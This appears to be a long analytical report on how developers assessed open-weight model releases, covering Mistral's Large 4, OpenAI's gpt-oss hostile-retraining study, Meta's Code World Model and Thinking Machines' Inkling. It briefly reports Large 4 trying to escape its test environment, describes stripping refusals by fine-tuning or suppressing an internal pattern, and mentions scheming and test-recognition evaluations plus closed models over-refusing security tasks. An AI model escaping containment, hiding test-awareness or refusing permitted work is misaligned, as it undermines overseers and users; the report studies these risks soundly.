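Mistral used the same method for its next large release. On 8 December 2023 it tweeted a link to an 87-gigabyte torrent with no other information, the software developer Simon Willison wrote in *Mixtral of experts*. The torrent held Mixtral 8x7B, a "mixture of experts" model divided into specialised parts, only some of which are used at each step. Mistral published a full write-up three days later.

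The lack of a safety report led to some confusion. VentureBeat cited Wharton professor Ethan Mollick's observation that the model seemed to have "no safety guardrails". But a version hosted on Hugging Face that VentureBeat tried refused a standard test question about making an incendiary weapon. Mollick and VentureBeat may have used different versions, or the hosted copy may have had a system prompt or filter. Without documentation from Mistral, readers couldn't tell whether the downloaded model would also refuse.

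At about the same time, Mistral began offering a stronger model, Mistral-medium, only through its API. The company most likely kept this model closed for commercial reasons, since it was also opening a paid platform.

In April 2024 Mistral posted a magnet link to Mixtral 8x22B, a 281-gigabyte download. Willison (2024), in *Mistral tweet a magnet link for mixtral-8x22b*, called this the company's "now standard operating procedure". He relied on Twitter rumours for how much text the model could take in at once, which suggests that the release lacked other documentation as well as safety information.

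### A standing notice

Mistral later warned in its general documentation that neither its base models nor its instruction-tuned models are "tuned for safety", because it wants users to test and refine moderation for their own purposes. The warning appears on a page called *Model weights*, which lists releases up to July 2025. The page refers anyone who wants a safer model to a tutorial on guardrails. It also links to Hugging Face and, for many models, to direct downloads of the raw files.

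This notice partly meets Röttger's request, since deployers who read it learn the models' safety status. However, it contains no measurements, and the same statement covers about thirty downloads, from a small mathematics model to one with 124 billion parameters.

Mistral's largest open release of 2025, Mistral Large 3, came with little more documentation. Mistral (2025) announced the 675-billion-parameter model on 2 December under the Apache 2.0 licence. The European Open Source AI Index (2026), which records what developers publish about their models, described the model card for Mistral Large 3 as mostly information about running the model and found no paper or datasheet. The index's link to the card leads to another company's model, so this entry should be treated with some caution.

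In August 2026 Mistral released Shieldstral, an open-weight safety classifier with 3 billion parameters. Deployers write their own rules in ordinary language, and the classifier answers yes or no on whether a text or image complies. In SiliconANGLE's example, it can apply a rule against malware instructions while allowing general discussion of cybersecurity. Shieldstral is far more practical for deployers than a system prompt, though they still have to choose to run it.

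### Mistral Large 4

Mistral opened access to Mistral Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, in stages. According to Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*, the company released a preview through its API on 6 October 2026, with monitoring and automatic blocking of malicious requests. It also prepared a private API for selected cybersecurity firms and state authorities, and planned to publish the weights on 27 October.

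The partners' task was to attack and probe the model before Mistral released the weights. Computertrends' *Mistral uvádí Large 4, svůj zatím nejvýkonnější model s otevřenými váhami* reports that they worked with a version with less moderation and extended cyber capabilities, so refusals were less likely to hide what it could do. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Reuters that the model had tried to go beyond its testing environment. He said the company had expected this and was able to prevent it, according to Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models*.

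Mistral released the weights on Hugging Face on 29 October, two days later than planned. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports that the released version had three more weeks of training than the preview. Its score on one coding test had risen from 28% to 41%. Findings from early October may therefore not fully apply to the released model.

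The licence is less permissive than Apache 2.0. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* describes it as a modified version of the open-source MIT licence that requires anyone offering the model as a service to have a commercial agreement with Mistral.

This time Mistral published a safety result on the day of release. It reported that Large 4 refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, averaged over the relevant prompts in three public test sets (JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and AgentHarm). Mistral measured refusal rates of 95% for the preview, 94% for Kimi K3, 87% for GLM-5.3 and 51% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Outsiders can check the Large 4 figure because Mistral named the test sets, which they could not do in September 2023. But the figure covers only one kind of misuse and applies only to the unmodified weights.

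Mistral's capability scores are more informative about what an attacker might gain, although the company published them to attract defenders. Large 4 scored 51% on the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index, which tests whether a model can find, reproduce and fix software flaws. Finding and reproducing a flaw are also steps in an attack. Two other open-weight models in Mistral's chart scored higher, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 57% and MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 56%, so the marginal risk of the release looks modest on this measure. LeMagIT's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (2026) judged that Artificial Analysis' tests confirmed Mistral's cybersecurity claims, but that opening the weights had revealed little about the model's strengths and faults.

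It is unclear whether Mistral has published its partners' red-teaming findings on misuse. The release post quotes a customer, the consultancy Booz Allen, endorsing the model's ability to detect vulnerabilities in source code, but this is not a safety result. According to news.at, Mistral concedes that the model could make real attacks easier and says it has adjusted the safeguards accordingly. The outlet could not determine from the company's documents how Large 4 is classified under the EU's AI Act.

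Mistral's reasons for releasing the model anyway are close to those it gave in 2023, with more emphasis on security. It argues that closed models' refusals hinder people defending their own systems. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* reports its claim that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero on one security benchmark because they refused parts of the task. Stock also sees the permanence of a release as an advantage, since nobody can cut customers off from a model they hold. He acknowledges, in remarks reported in CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users*, that "it's impossible to contain access" once the model is out.

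Mistral does not apply this reasoning to all its models. Le Café du Geek's *Mistral Large 4 dévoile ses poids* (2026) reports that the company offers a variant of Large 4 for advanced security work, including penetration testing, only to vetted partners under contract. They may use it only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test. This restriction achieves less if others can easily fine-tune the public weights into a similar model.

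## gpt-oss: testing the model after hostile retraining

In 2025 OpenAI prepared its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. On 11 July its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the launch planned for the following week. He said OpenAI needed time for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, because it could not take the weights back once they were out. He gave no new date and did not name the tests.

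OpenAI released the models on 5 August. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, has 117 billion parameters and runs on a single data-centre graphics processor, while gpt-oss-20b has 21 billion and runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI released both under the Apache 2.0 licence, and people could download them from Hugging Face without applying for access.

OpenAI published two safety documents on the same day. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers refusals and dangerous capabilities. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI retrained the larger model as an attacker might and measured what it could then do. At least part of this work came after the postponement, since the comparison models included Kimi K2, which came out on 11 July.

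### Refusals in the released models

Nearly all of OpenAI's recent models score close to 100% on its older set of disallowed requests, so the set no longer distinguishes between them. OpenAI therefore added a harder set based on real users' long conversations. On this set, gpt-oss-120b's share of safe answers ranged from 96.7% for sexual content involving minors to 69.2% for non-violent illicit activity. OpenAI's closed model o4-mini scored 65.8% in the latter category. OpenAI also reports at least 97.9% safe answers to known jailbreaks in every category.

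The models did less well at putting a deployer's instructions ahead of a user's. In one test, the system message forbids a certain reply and the user tries to trick the model into giving it. The larger model withheld the reply 78.0% of the time, compared with 91.7% for o4-mini. This matters to companies that rely on a system prompt for moderation, as Mistral had suggested for Mistral 7B. OpenAI warns that some deployers will need to add their own safeguards to match the protection in its products.

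### The attacker and the tests

An attacker could retrain the model to remove its refusals. Wallace and colleagues assume an attacker with technical skill, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker can't build a comparable model from scratch but can retrain gpt-oss-120b extensively. OpenAI simulated such an attack using its own best training methods.

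OpenAI retrained gpt-oss to remove its refusals and to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. After the refusals were removed, the model declined almost no unsafe prompts and kept its general ability. The biology version trained on relevant tasks with a web browser. The cybersecurity version trained on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden string. OpenAI kept the retrained weights private and described the procedure only in outline to avoid helping real attackers.

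OpenAI chose these two fields because it thought an attacker could plausibly get the model to "High" capability in them. High is a level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on capabilities that could cause severe harm. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful extra help towards creating a known biological threat. The framework also tracks AI self-improvement, but OpenAI judged gpt-oss too far from High in that area for retraining to get it there.

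Wallace and colleagues compared the results with three open-weight models from Chinese developers (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below High. They used a version of o3 without refusals for the biology tests.

There were four main biology tests. The tacit knowledge test has multiple-choice questions about know-how that specialists seldom write down. The free-response questions cover the stages of making a biological weapon, from the idea to the release. In ProtocolQA, the model has to explain why a published laboratory procedure with an error in it went wrong. TroubleshootingBench uses the same task with procedures that scientists wrote up from their own work and that are not online. All scores are percentages.

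| Model | Tacit knowledge | Free response | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b with its safety training | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, refusals removed | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b, retrained for biology, with browsing | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 68.7 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 74.6 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
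| Qwen 3 Thinking | 67.8 | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
| o3, refusals removed, with browsing | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| Human experts | 80 | about 20 | 54 | 36.4 |

The expert baselines are hard to match. The 80% for tacit knowledge is the score from taking the answer most experts chose for each question, and the 36.4% for TroubleshootingBench is the score of an expert at the 80th percentile.

The free-response column shows that refusals can hide much of a model's ability. With its safety training, gpt-oss-120b scored zero because it refused to answer. Removing the refusals alone raised its score to 62.5%, about three times the expert figure.

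Retraining did much less for laboratory troubleshooting. It added fewer than three points on ProtocolQA and on TroubleshootingBench, and left the model well short of the experts on both. The retrained model also stayed behind o3 on these tests by a clear margin. On tacit knowledge the two were about equal. (Wallace and colleagues write that the retrained model was one point ahead, but their chart and the model card both put o3 first.)

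SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four further tests. On average, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. SecureBio also tried longer design tasks and probed the model by hand. According to OpenAI, SecureBio concluded from all this work that the retrained model was less reliable than o3 and gave less depth.

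### Cybersecurity

The cybersecurity version improved slightly on professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, though the gain could be due to chance, and it scored 3 percentage points below o3. OpenAI also tested the models on five emulated computer networks, where they had to plan and chain together several steps of an attack. Every model scored 0% without hints.

Wallace and colleagues give several reasons for the small gain. Unlike in biology, the original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The browser helped little because the retrained model did not try to use it in 74% of cases. Most failures came from general weaknesses that further security training did not fix, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach.

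They also estimated how much an attacker could gain by letting the model try repeatedly. They modelled the chance of at least one success in k tries as 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α), where p is the chance of success on a single try. The exponent α accounts for the model often failing again in the same way, which makes extra tries less useful than independent ones would be. On this estimate, the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That may be practical for someone searching published code for flaws on their own machine, but it is much less so for an intruder trying to stay unnoticed on a live network.

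### The case for release

OpenAI's reasoning can be written as three premises:

1. A capable attacker could not retrain gpt-oss-120b to reach High in biology or cybersecurity.
2. On most biology tests, existing open-weight models come close to the retrained model.
3. It is acceptable to release a model that stays below High and adds little to what people can already download.

If all three hold, OpenAI could publish the weights. Wallace and colleagues say that their results contributed to this decision but did not settle it. In the abstract of the 2026 conference version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, they draw the more limited conclusion that the net new harm from the release is small.

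The claim that the model stays below High in cybersecurity looks well supported. The model failed on every emulated network, and several methods of improving its performance made little difference. The evidence in biology is less reassuring. OpenAI had placed o3 below High but treated ChatGPT agent, a product it launched in July 2025, as High. The model roughly matches o3 on several tests, so it is probably not far below the High threshold.

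High is defined by how much a model helps a novice, but none of the published results comes from a human uplift trial. Most of the test questions are harmless stand-ins for steps that an attacker might find difficult. A model could do well on them and still be of little use to a beginner in a laboratory, or do badly and still help in some way that the tests miss.

Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that their study is not a true worst case. Their specialised training data was fairly small, their tools were basic, and they did not try restoring the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. An attacker might gain little by restoring it, however. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets by about half for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, and the two models still scored about the same on biology once their refusals were removed. This result also suggests that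 the cut had not made gpt-oss much safer, though halving some datasets is much milder than removing dangerous material altogether.

OpenAI estimated what someone could do with gpt-oss-120b using the best training methods it had in the summer of 2025. Released weights cannot be recalled, and people who hold them can apply better methods as these are developed. More testing in 2025 could not have removed this limitation. The threshold claim is best read as applying to the time of release, and it becomes less certain every year after that.

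### METR's review

OpenAI asked three outside parties to check its method before the release: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR's published account of the review is the main independent evidence about how OpenAI conducted the study.

METR's review was limited to recommendations about catastrophic risk that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights. It worked from an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a retrained version of o4-mini. OpenAI took the reviewers' comments into account when it ran the experiments on gpt-oss-120b.

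METR made 17 recommendations and marked 6 as urgent. OpenAI acted on several of them. It replaced a version of ProtocolQA that had overstated performance and reran the models on the new one. It also added training data closer to that test, stated its assumptions about the attacker, and showed which low scores came from refusals and which from lack of ability.

METR reports that OpenAI counted 9 of the 17 recommendations as adopted, but METR's own table shows 8, including 5 of the 6 urgent ones. Across all reviewers, OpenAI reports acting on 11 of 22 recommendations, and on 9 of the 12 that reviewers had marked as urgent.

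OpenAI explained why it rejected the other three urgent items. Reviewers had asked it to let the model make several attempts throughout the evaluations and keep the best one, but OpenAI said its partial trials suggested little further gain. They had also proposed dropping ProtocolQA from the risk thresholds because the test reflects real laboratory work imperfectly, but OpenAI thought this would leave a major gap. Finally, OpenAI declined to estimate how far an open model could fill in the answers that a closed model refuses to give. It said the exercise would reveal little because closed models seldom refuse the harmless stand-in questions. This is a fair answer, though it also shows how different those questions are from a real malicious request.

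Of the urgent items, METR was least satisfied with the one on the meaning of High. It had asked for clear criteria, such as which expert scores a model would have to beat. OpenAI replied that it decides holistically, considering test results, threat models and available safeguards. When METR raised the matter again after publication, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning that it had set them before seeing the results. It did not share the thresholds, its reasons for choosing them or how it registered them.

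The model card gives the 80th-percentile expert score, 36.4%, as an indicative threshold on TroubleshootingBench, and says that gpt-oss-120b falls below the thresholds for complex protocol troubleshooting. But it does not explain how many tests a model would have to pass to count as High.

The missing rule for what counts as High could change the verdict. METR notes that o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on three of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. If High requires a model to beat experts on every test, the retrained gpt-oss-120b was well below it, because it scored 28.2% on ProtocolQA against the experts' 54%. If beating them on most tests is enough, a model that roughly matches o3 would be much closer to High. Without the rule, outsiders cannot use the published scores to check OpenAI's conclusion.

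METR had also signed a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. It reports one material change, which OpenAI requested because it regards drafts as confidential. METR's discussion of the thresholds had originally mentioned differences between the early draft and the published paper, and OpenAI asked it to remove this. METR says that its conclusions stayed the same, but its published account doesn't describe what those differences were.

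### Comparison with other open models

The claim that existing open models come close to the retrained one on most tests is fair if a 4.4-point gap counts as close. The best of the three existing models scored 1.1 points lower on tacit knowledge, 5.3 points higher on the free-response questions, and 4.4 points lower on ProtocolQA. On TroubleshootingBench it scored 7.3 points lower, a gap of about four questions out of 52 that Wallace and colleagues found statistically significant.

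The pattern is a little worrying because gpt-oss-120b led on the two tests of laboratory troubleshooting, where models still trailed experts and further improvement might matter most. On TroubleshootingBench, the model with its ordinary safety training was already 4.6 points ahead of the best rival, so retraining was not the main reason for the lead.

On the other hand, the comparison probably overstates the marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss. OpenAI retrained its own model and gave it a browser, but tested the others without retraining or a browser, using jailbreak prompts to get past their refusals. An attacker could retrain DeepSeek R1 too, so the comparison understates what the rivals could do, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge.

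The estimate of marginal risk also changed during the study. OpenAI began by comparing its model mainly with DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found that the retrained gpt-oss generally did better. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking then came out in July 2025, and OpenAI's follow-up tests found them competitive with the retrained model. The same weights would have added more risk if OpenAI had published them in June. Marginal risk therefore depends partly on the release date, and it can fall while a developer waits for rivals to release their models, even if its own model becomes no safer.

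### When every developer compares itself with the last release

Marginal risk matters because withholding a model protects nobody if attackers can already download an equally capable one, and it deprives honest users of whatever the new model does better. But if each developer justifies its release by correctly noting that its model is only slightly more dangerous than the last one, the total risk can rise without limit.

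On TroubleshootingBench, the retrained gpt-oss-120b scored 7.3 points above the best existing open model. If two later releases each improved on their predecessor by the same amount, the score would reach 40.3%, above OpenAI's indicative threshold of 36.4%. Each developer could have made the same argument about its own small step. These steps are illustrative, and the real ones may be smaller because OpenAI had not retrained the rival models.

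Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well, since a series of releases could otherwise reach high or critical levels without a clear jump in any one of them. OpenAI's own case includes an absolute limit, because it claims that the model stays below High. This limit would stop the escalation, so it matters a good deal that the company keeps its thresholds private. If a developer could change its limit without outsiders knowing, they could rely only on the marginal argument.

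The limit is also more likely to matter as models improve. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open-weight models might eventually reach High if progress continued. They thought releasing such models safely would then require new methods, such as making weights resistant to hostile retraining, along with stronger defences in society against biological and cyber threats.

### Meta's evaluation of Code World Model

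Within two months, Meta was using gpt-oss as its point of comparison. In September 2025 it released Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model for writing and reasoning about computer code. Users must share their contact information to download it from Meta's Hugging Face page. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (Song, Ney and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the model posed no frontier risks beyond those already present, and gave this as the reason for releasing it.

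Meta tested Code World Model against gpt-oss-120b, its own Llama 4 Maverick, and Qwen3-Coder, a much larger model from Alibaba. According to the 2026 edition of Meta's report, Code World Model and Qwen3-Coder each solved 10 of 40 public capture-the-flag challenges, while gpt-oss-120b solved 11 and Llama 4 Maverick solved 7. None of the four fully broke into any of ten practice machines. Meta found a similar pattern in chemistry and biology, where Code World Model performed at or below the level of the others. It rated the overall risk "moderate".

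Meta left hostile retraining out of its testing, explaining that it had assumed anyone misusing the model would have no expertise in developing language models. It called retraining a valuable direction, cited OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, and said it intended to try the method on later open models.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety evaluations, called this reasoning "totally wrong" for an open-weight model. One skilled person can alter the model and publish the result for everyone else, as Tse and colleagues also point out.

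Stein-Perlman was less sure that the omission changed Meta's results. He thought models would rarely refuse most of Meta's tests, so removing refusals might not raise the scores much. He also acknowledged that further training in dangerous skills might not matter if attackers could train already available open models in the same way. He considered the report Meta's best published evaluation up to then, but mediocre overall.

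In some cybersecurity challenges, Meta saw a model describe in general terms how to solve the problem without carrying out the steps. Meta thought this might be an effect of safety training, and agreed that a more comprehensive evaluation would include hostile retraining. Several of these replies came from gpt-oss-120b, which solved none of the hardest challenges. If safety training held back the compared models by different amounts, their scores do not show which would be most useful to an attacker.

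Meta's conclusion is probably still right for Code World Model. The model was smaller than its rivals and rarely beat them, and OpenAI's retraining had added very little capability in cybersecurity, where a coding model seems most likely to be dangerous. These facts support the conclusion better than the assumption about unskilled users does. The same reasoning would not apply to a model that outperformed its rivals or that refused most dangerous questions, as gpt-oss-120b did in the free-response biology test.

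Few developers have published a test like OpenAI's, though the developer of Inkling, another open-weight model, also ran one. Meta had still not kept its promise as of the later edition of its report, dated May 2026. The card for Muse Glimmer, which came out that August, has no result from such a test either.

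## Inkling: widening access in stages

OpenAI tested gpt-oss thoroughly before release, but the release itself was still a single, irreversible decision. In a staged release, a developer splits that decision into smaller ones and tries to learn from each before making the next.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, starting with a small version and publishing larger ones over the following months. The model could write coherent paragraphs, which was new, and the company didn't know whether people would use it for purposes such as phishing. In a comment to NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, OpenAI (2024) recalled that it had wanted to give people time to study the models, discuss their effects on society and assess what happened after each stage. It saw no significant misuse and then published the full weights.

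The lack of reported misuse was fairly weak evidence of safety, because OpenAI released weights publicly at every stage and would have learned of misuse only if somebody else noticed it. Each release was also irreversible, though the early ones involved weaker models.

GPT-3, which followed in 2020, was much more capable. This time OpenAI kept the weights private and offered access through an API. It said that sales would help pay for its research and that an API would make it easier to respond to misuse. OpenAI could not predict how people would use the model, so it thought starting with a hosted service and broadening access over time was "inherently safer". As an example of the benefit, it later cited its work with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

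OpenAI staged GPT-2 by releasing successively larger models, and GPT-3 by giving more people access to the same model. The second method keeps every step reversible, but it doesn't have to end in open weights. OpenAI published no more open-weight language models until gpt-oss, five years after GPT-3.

### The stages in Thinking Machines' policy

Thinking Machines is an AI company led by Mira Murati, who was at OpenAI when it held back the full GPT-2, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). On 31 July 2026 the company published a policy of starting with hosted access, as OpenAI did with GPT-3, and working towards open weights. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* argues that the safety of a release depends on both the model and how well the rest of society can defend itself, and that at each step the developer should choose the most open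 option the evidence supports.

A release can begin by giving a limited group inference access, which lets its members send the model requests and read the answers. If the group includes people who defend computer networks, they can find and patch weaknesses in their systems before attackers get the same tool. Anthropic did this in Project Glasswing by giving a few trusted organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. The developer can cut off any member's access, though members keep what they have already learned.

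Monitored general access opens the service to the public. The developer can watch how a much larger and less carefully chosen group uses the model, and try to anticipate how people might misuse it once the developer's controls are gone. At this stage, the developer can still close accounts, tighten its filters or withdraw the model.

Hosted fine-tuning gives customers more access than ordinary requests but less than open weights. Customers train their own version of the model, while the provider runs the training and keeps the weights. On Tinker, Thinking Machines' fine-tuning service, customers can supply the data, write the training procedure and choose the loss function, the formula that scores the model's errors. The company thinks this provides most of the benefits of openness. It accepts that a malicious customer could do more damage this way than with requests alone, but the provider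 can monitor the work and revoke access.

Thinking Machines would give this access to vetted defenders so that they can build better tools. It cites the team that won the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, after fine-tuning a model to find and fix software vulnerabilities. The defensive case is reasonable, though the company also has a commercial interest in a stage that runs on its own platform.

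White-box access lets vetted safety researchers examine the weights and the activity inside the model. Researchers with this kind of access have found that refusals depend heavily on the first few words of an answer, and that suppressing a single internal pattern can stop the model from refusing. They used models whose weights were already public, so the findings also count in favour of open release. A developer can revoke access if researchers work on its machines, but if they receive the files, the weights can leak beyond its control, as those of Meta's LLaMA did. Thinking Machines mentions "controlled conditions" but doesn't specify which arrangement it means.

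Once the weights are open, everyone has access and the developer cannot revoke it. The developer can still learn from reported incidents and from the modified versions that people publish. Thinking Machines does not consider this stage inevitable. It would reconsider releasing a model it had held back if society's defences improved.

### Which models went through the stages

Inkling did not go through these stages. Thinking Machines put the full weights on Hugging Face on 15 July 2026, the same day it opened the model for fine-tuning on Tinker. Four outside organisations had tested it beforehand, but the public had no period of monitored access. The company also previewed a smaller model, Inkling-Small, that day, but withheld its weights until it finished testing the model. It released them on 30 July, the day before it published the policy.

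The company first applied the policy to Inkling 2 Small, a 594-billion-parameter model that it launched on Tinker on 5 November with closed weights. According to Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), the company planned to publish the weights the following week, after outside safety testing and red-teaming. Customers could fine-tune the model immediately but could not download the results until the original weights came out. The company had also tried early versions on the coding tool OpenCode under the name Fledge-Alpha, though it describes this as a test of coding performance rather than safety.

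There was more reason for caution with this model. In *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026), Artificial Analysis gave it 31 points on a general capability index, 18 more than Inkling-Small, and expected it to become the highest-scoring open-weight model from outside China. A week of general access gives defenders little time to learn from a model and act on what they learn, although under the policy stages are meant to move quickly. The company also announced the timetable before the outside tests were complete, which suggests that it expected them to support release.

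### How Thinking Machines assessed Inkling

For the first two models, the company mainly asked whether publishing the weights would add risk beyond existing open-weight models, much as OpenAI and Meta had done. It began with three sets of internal tests. The first covered cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, including whether the model could apply relevant knowledge in realistic settings. The second used direct requests for harmful content, as well as tasks in which the model operates tools. The third paired harmful prompts with similar-looking harmless ones, in 17 languages and as text, images and audio.

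The four outside organisations each took a different subject:

- Scale AI looked for general misuse that broke the company's rules for the model.
- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, covering suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety.
- FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity and weapons.
- Apollo Research tested for sabotage, for scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend) and for whether the model recognises that it is being tested.

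Thinking Machines reports that none of them found a capability that would meaningfully increase risk beyond that of existing open-weight models or, where safeguards were the relevant question, safeguards meaningfully weaker than those models have. This standard is relative, so a model could meet it while giving poor answers to a suicidal user if other open models did the same.

Thinking Machines also retrained both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated its weapons and cybersecurity tests. It found that the retrained models gave attackers no new help and still performed comparably to other open-weight models. The company describes only removing refusals, without the extra training in biology and hacking that OpenAI gave gpt-oss. Judging by OpenAI's results, removing refusals probably reveals most of what a moderately skilled attacker could get from a model. But the omission is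 a little odd for a model whose main selling point is how well it responds to further training.

Thinking Machines says it considered whether easy customisation, or the ability to handle images and audio, would make harmful capabilities easier to access, but it gives no separate result for this. The question matters more for Inkling-Small, which performs about as well as Inkling at roughly a quarter of the size, according to Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026). A compressed version of the smaller model runs on one high-end data-centre graphics processor, while Inkling needs four.

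### Scores for refusals, summaries for the rest

The policy post contains no scores. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) and *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) give numerical safety results only for two public test sets, FORTRESS and StrongREJECT. FORTRESS contains adversarial prompts, which a model should resist, and harmless ones, which it should answer. StrongREJECT contains harmful requests, which a model should refuse. In the table below, higher percentages are better in every column, and the last two models are closed.

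| Model | FORTRESS, adversarial | FORTRESS, harmless | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 78.0 | 95.9 | 98.6 |
| Inkling-Small | 71.6 | 96.9 | 98.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 71.3 | 90.0 | 98.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 65.6 | 97.2 | 99.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.0 | 98.5 | 98.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.4 | 98.1 | 98.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.0 | 55.1 | 98.7 |

StrongREJECT hardly separates the models, since every model in both cards scored above 97%. The FORTRESS results are more useful. Inkling did better on the adversarial prompts than the other open-weight models in its card, and rejected few harmless ones. Inkling-Small was less impressive, and its card shows another open-weight model, MiniMax M2.7, at 86.3%.

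These scores all measure refusals in the original weights, and the company does not count refusals as a durable safeguard. It reports only its conclusion on questions that bear more on release, such as what the retrained versions could do in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI had published scores for gpt-oss at each step of its retraining, so outsiders could see where its claims were weakest. Willison (2026) found Inkling's card much shorter than he had come to expect from US laboratories.

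The card discloses that Inkling sometimes complies when a user frames a harmful request indirectly or as role-play, a weakness the policy post leaves out. It advises deployers to add filters such as Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta. It also says that the model was "materially below frontier capabilities" in tests related to loss of control. The card mentions outside testing, but only the policy post names the testers.

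Naming the testers tells readers whom to ask, but it would help more if the testers published their own findings, as METR did after reviewing OpenAI's method. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists the organisation's assessments of other companies' models and had no entry for Inkling as of 6 August 2026. Its entries can be unflattering, such as Apollo's report that Meta's Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any model it had examined before. The other three organisations may have published reports, but neither the card nor the policy post quotes one.

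The company's conclusion is still plausible. Thinking Machines' *Inkling* (2026) acknowledges that the model was not the strongest available, open or closed. According to the card, Inkling scored below GLM-5.2, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on a test of graduate-level science questions and on several coding tests. A model that is less capable in general than other open models is unlikely to be much more capable than them in dangerous skills, unless its developer trained it for those skills. This reasoning would be much less reassuring about Inkling 2 Small.

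### Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data

If a model's refusals are easy to remove, its developer could try to ensure that the model has little dangerous knowledge. Thinking Machines questions the common assumption that dangerous capabilities appear automatically as models become more intelligent. It argues that much of biology consists of specific findings, such as which reagent works under which conditions, that a model learns from particular documents and could not work out by reasoning. Removing those documents before training might therefore keep the model from acquiring the knowledge without affecting ordinary use.

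The main evidence the company cites is *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by O'Brien and colleagues. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and filtered documents related to biological threats out of the training data for some of them. The filtered models did worse than the others on questions about such threats but about as well on unrelated tasks. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning much better than models with safeguards added after training.

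The difference is plausible because an attacker has to find the missing material and train the model on it. That takes more data and expertise than removing refusals, but a well-resourced group might already have the material.

The result is less certain to carry over to a model like Inkling, which has about 140 times as many parameters. Thinking Machines acknowledges that a capable model might work out what the filter removed. The mild filter that OpenAI used for gpt-oss also seems to have made little difference. Inkling doesn't test the idea either, because Thinking Machines says in the model card only that data curation "may include" filtering for safety, and doesn't say whether it removed any material on weapons.

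Filtering seems less promising for cybersecurity, although Thinking Machines does not discuss the difference in detail. Finding a flaw in a program takes mostly the same skills as repairing it: reading code, predicting what it will do and testing the prediction. A developer can't filter out those skills without ruining the model's ability to program. Thinking Machines trained Inkling 2 Small on hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks, and some of that ability will presumably transfer to attacks. An attacker can also restore missing hacking skills more easily than missing biology knowledge, because a computer can check immediately whether an attack worked, while a laboratory experiment takes time, materials and trained staff. Filtering out published attack code might still slow down a novice.

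### What the company has not settled

Thinking Machines calls its policy a high-level framework and says it has not decided what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next, or how uncertainty should affect that decision. It also leaves open which changes in capability or accessibility should pause a release, and how to measure whether society is ready.

The evidence for moving to open weights is especially hard to gather. Suppose 10,000 people use a monitored service and the developer finds no serious misuse. Even if the monitoring misses nothing and these users are typical of the people who will later download the weights, the true share of misusers could be as high as 0.03% at 95% confidence. (With no cases among n people, the upper limit is about 3/n.) Among a million downloaders, that would be 300 people. The users are probably not typical, since anyone planning an attack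 has good reason to wait for the download rather than use a service that keeps logs.

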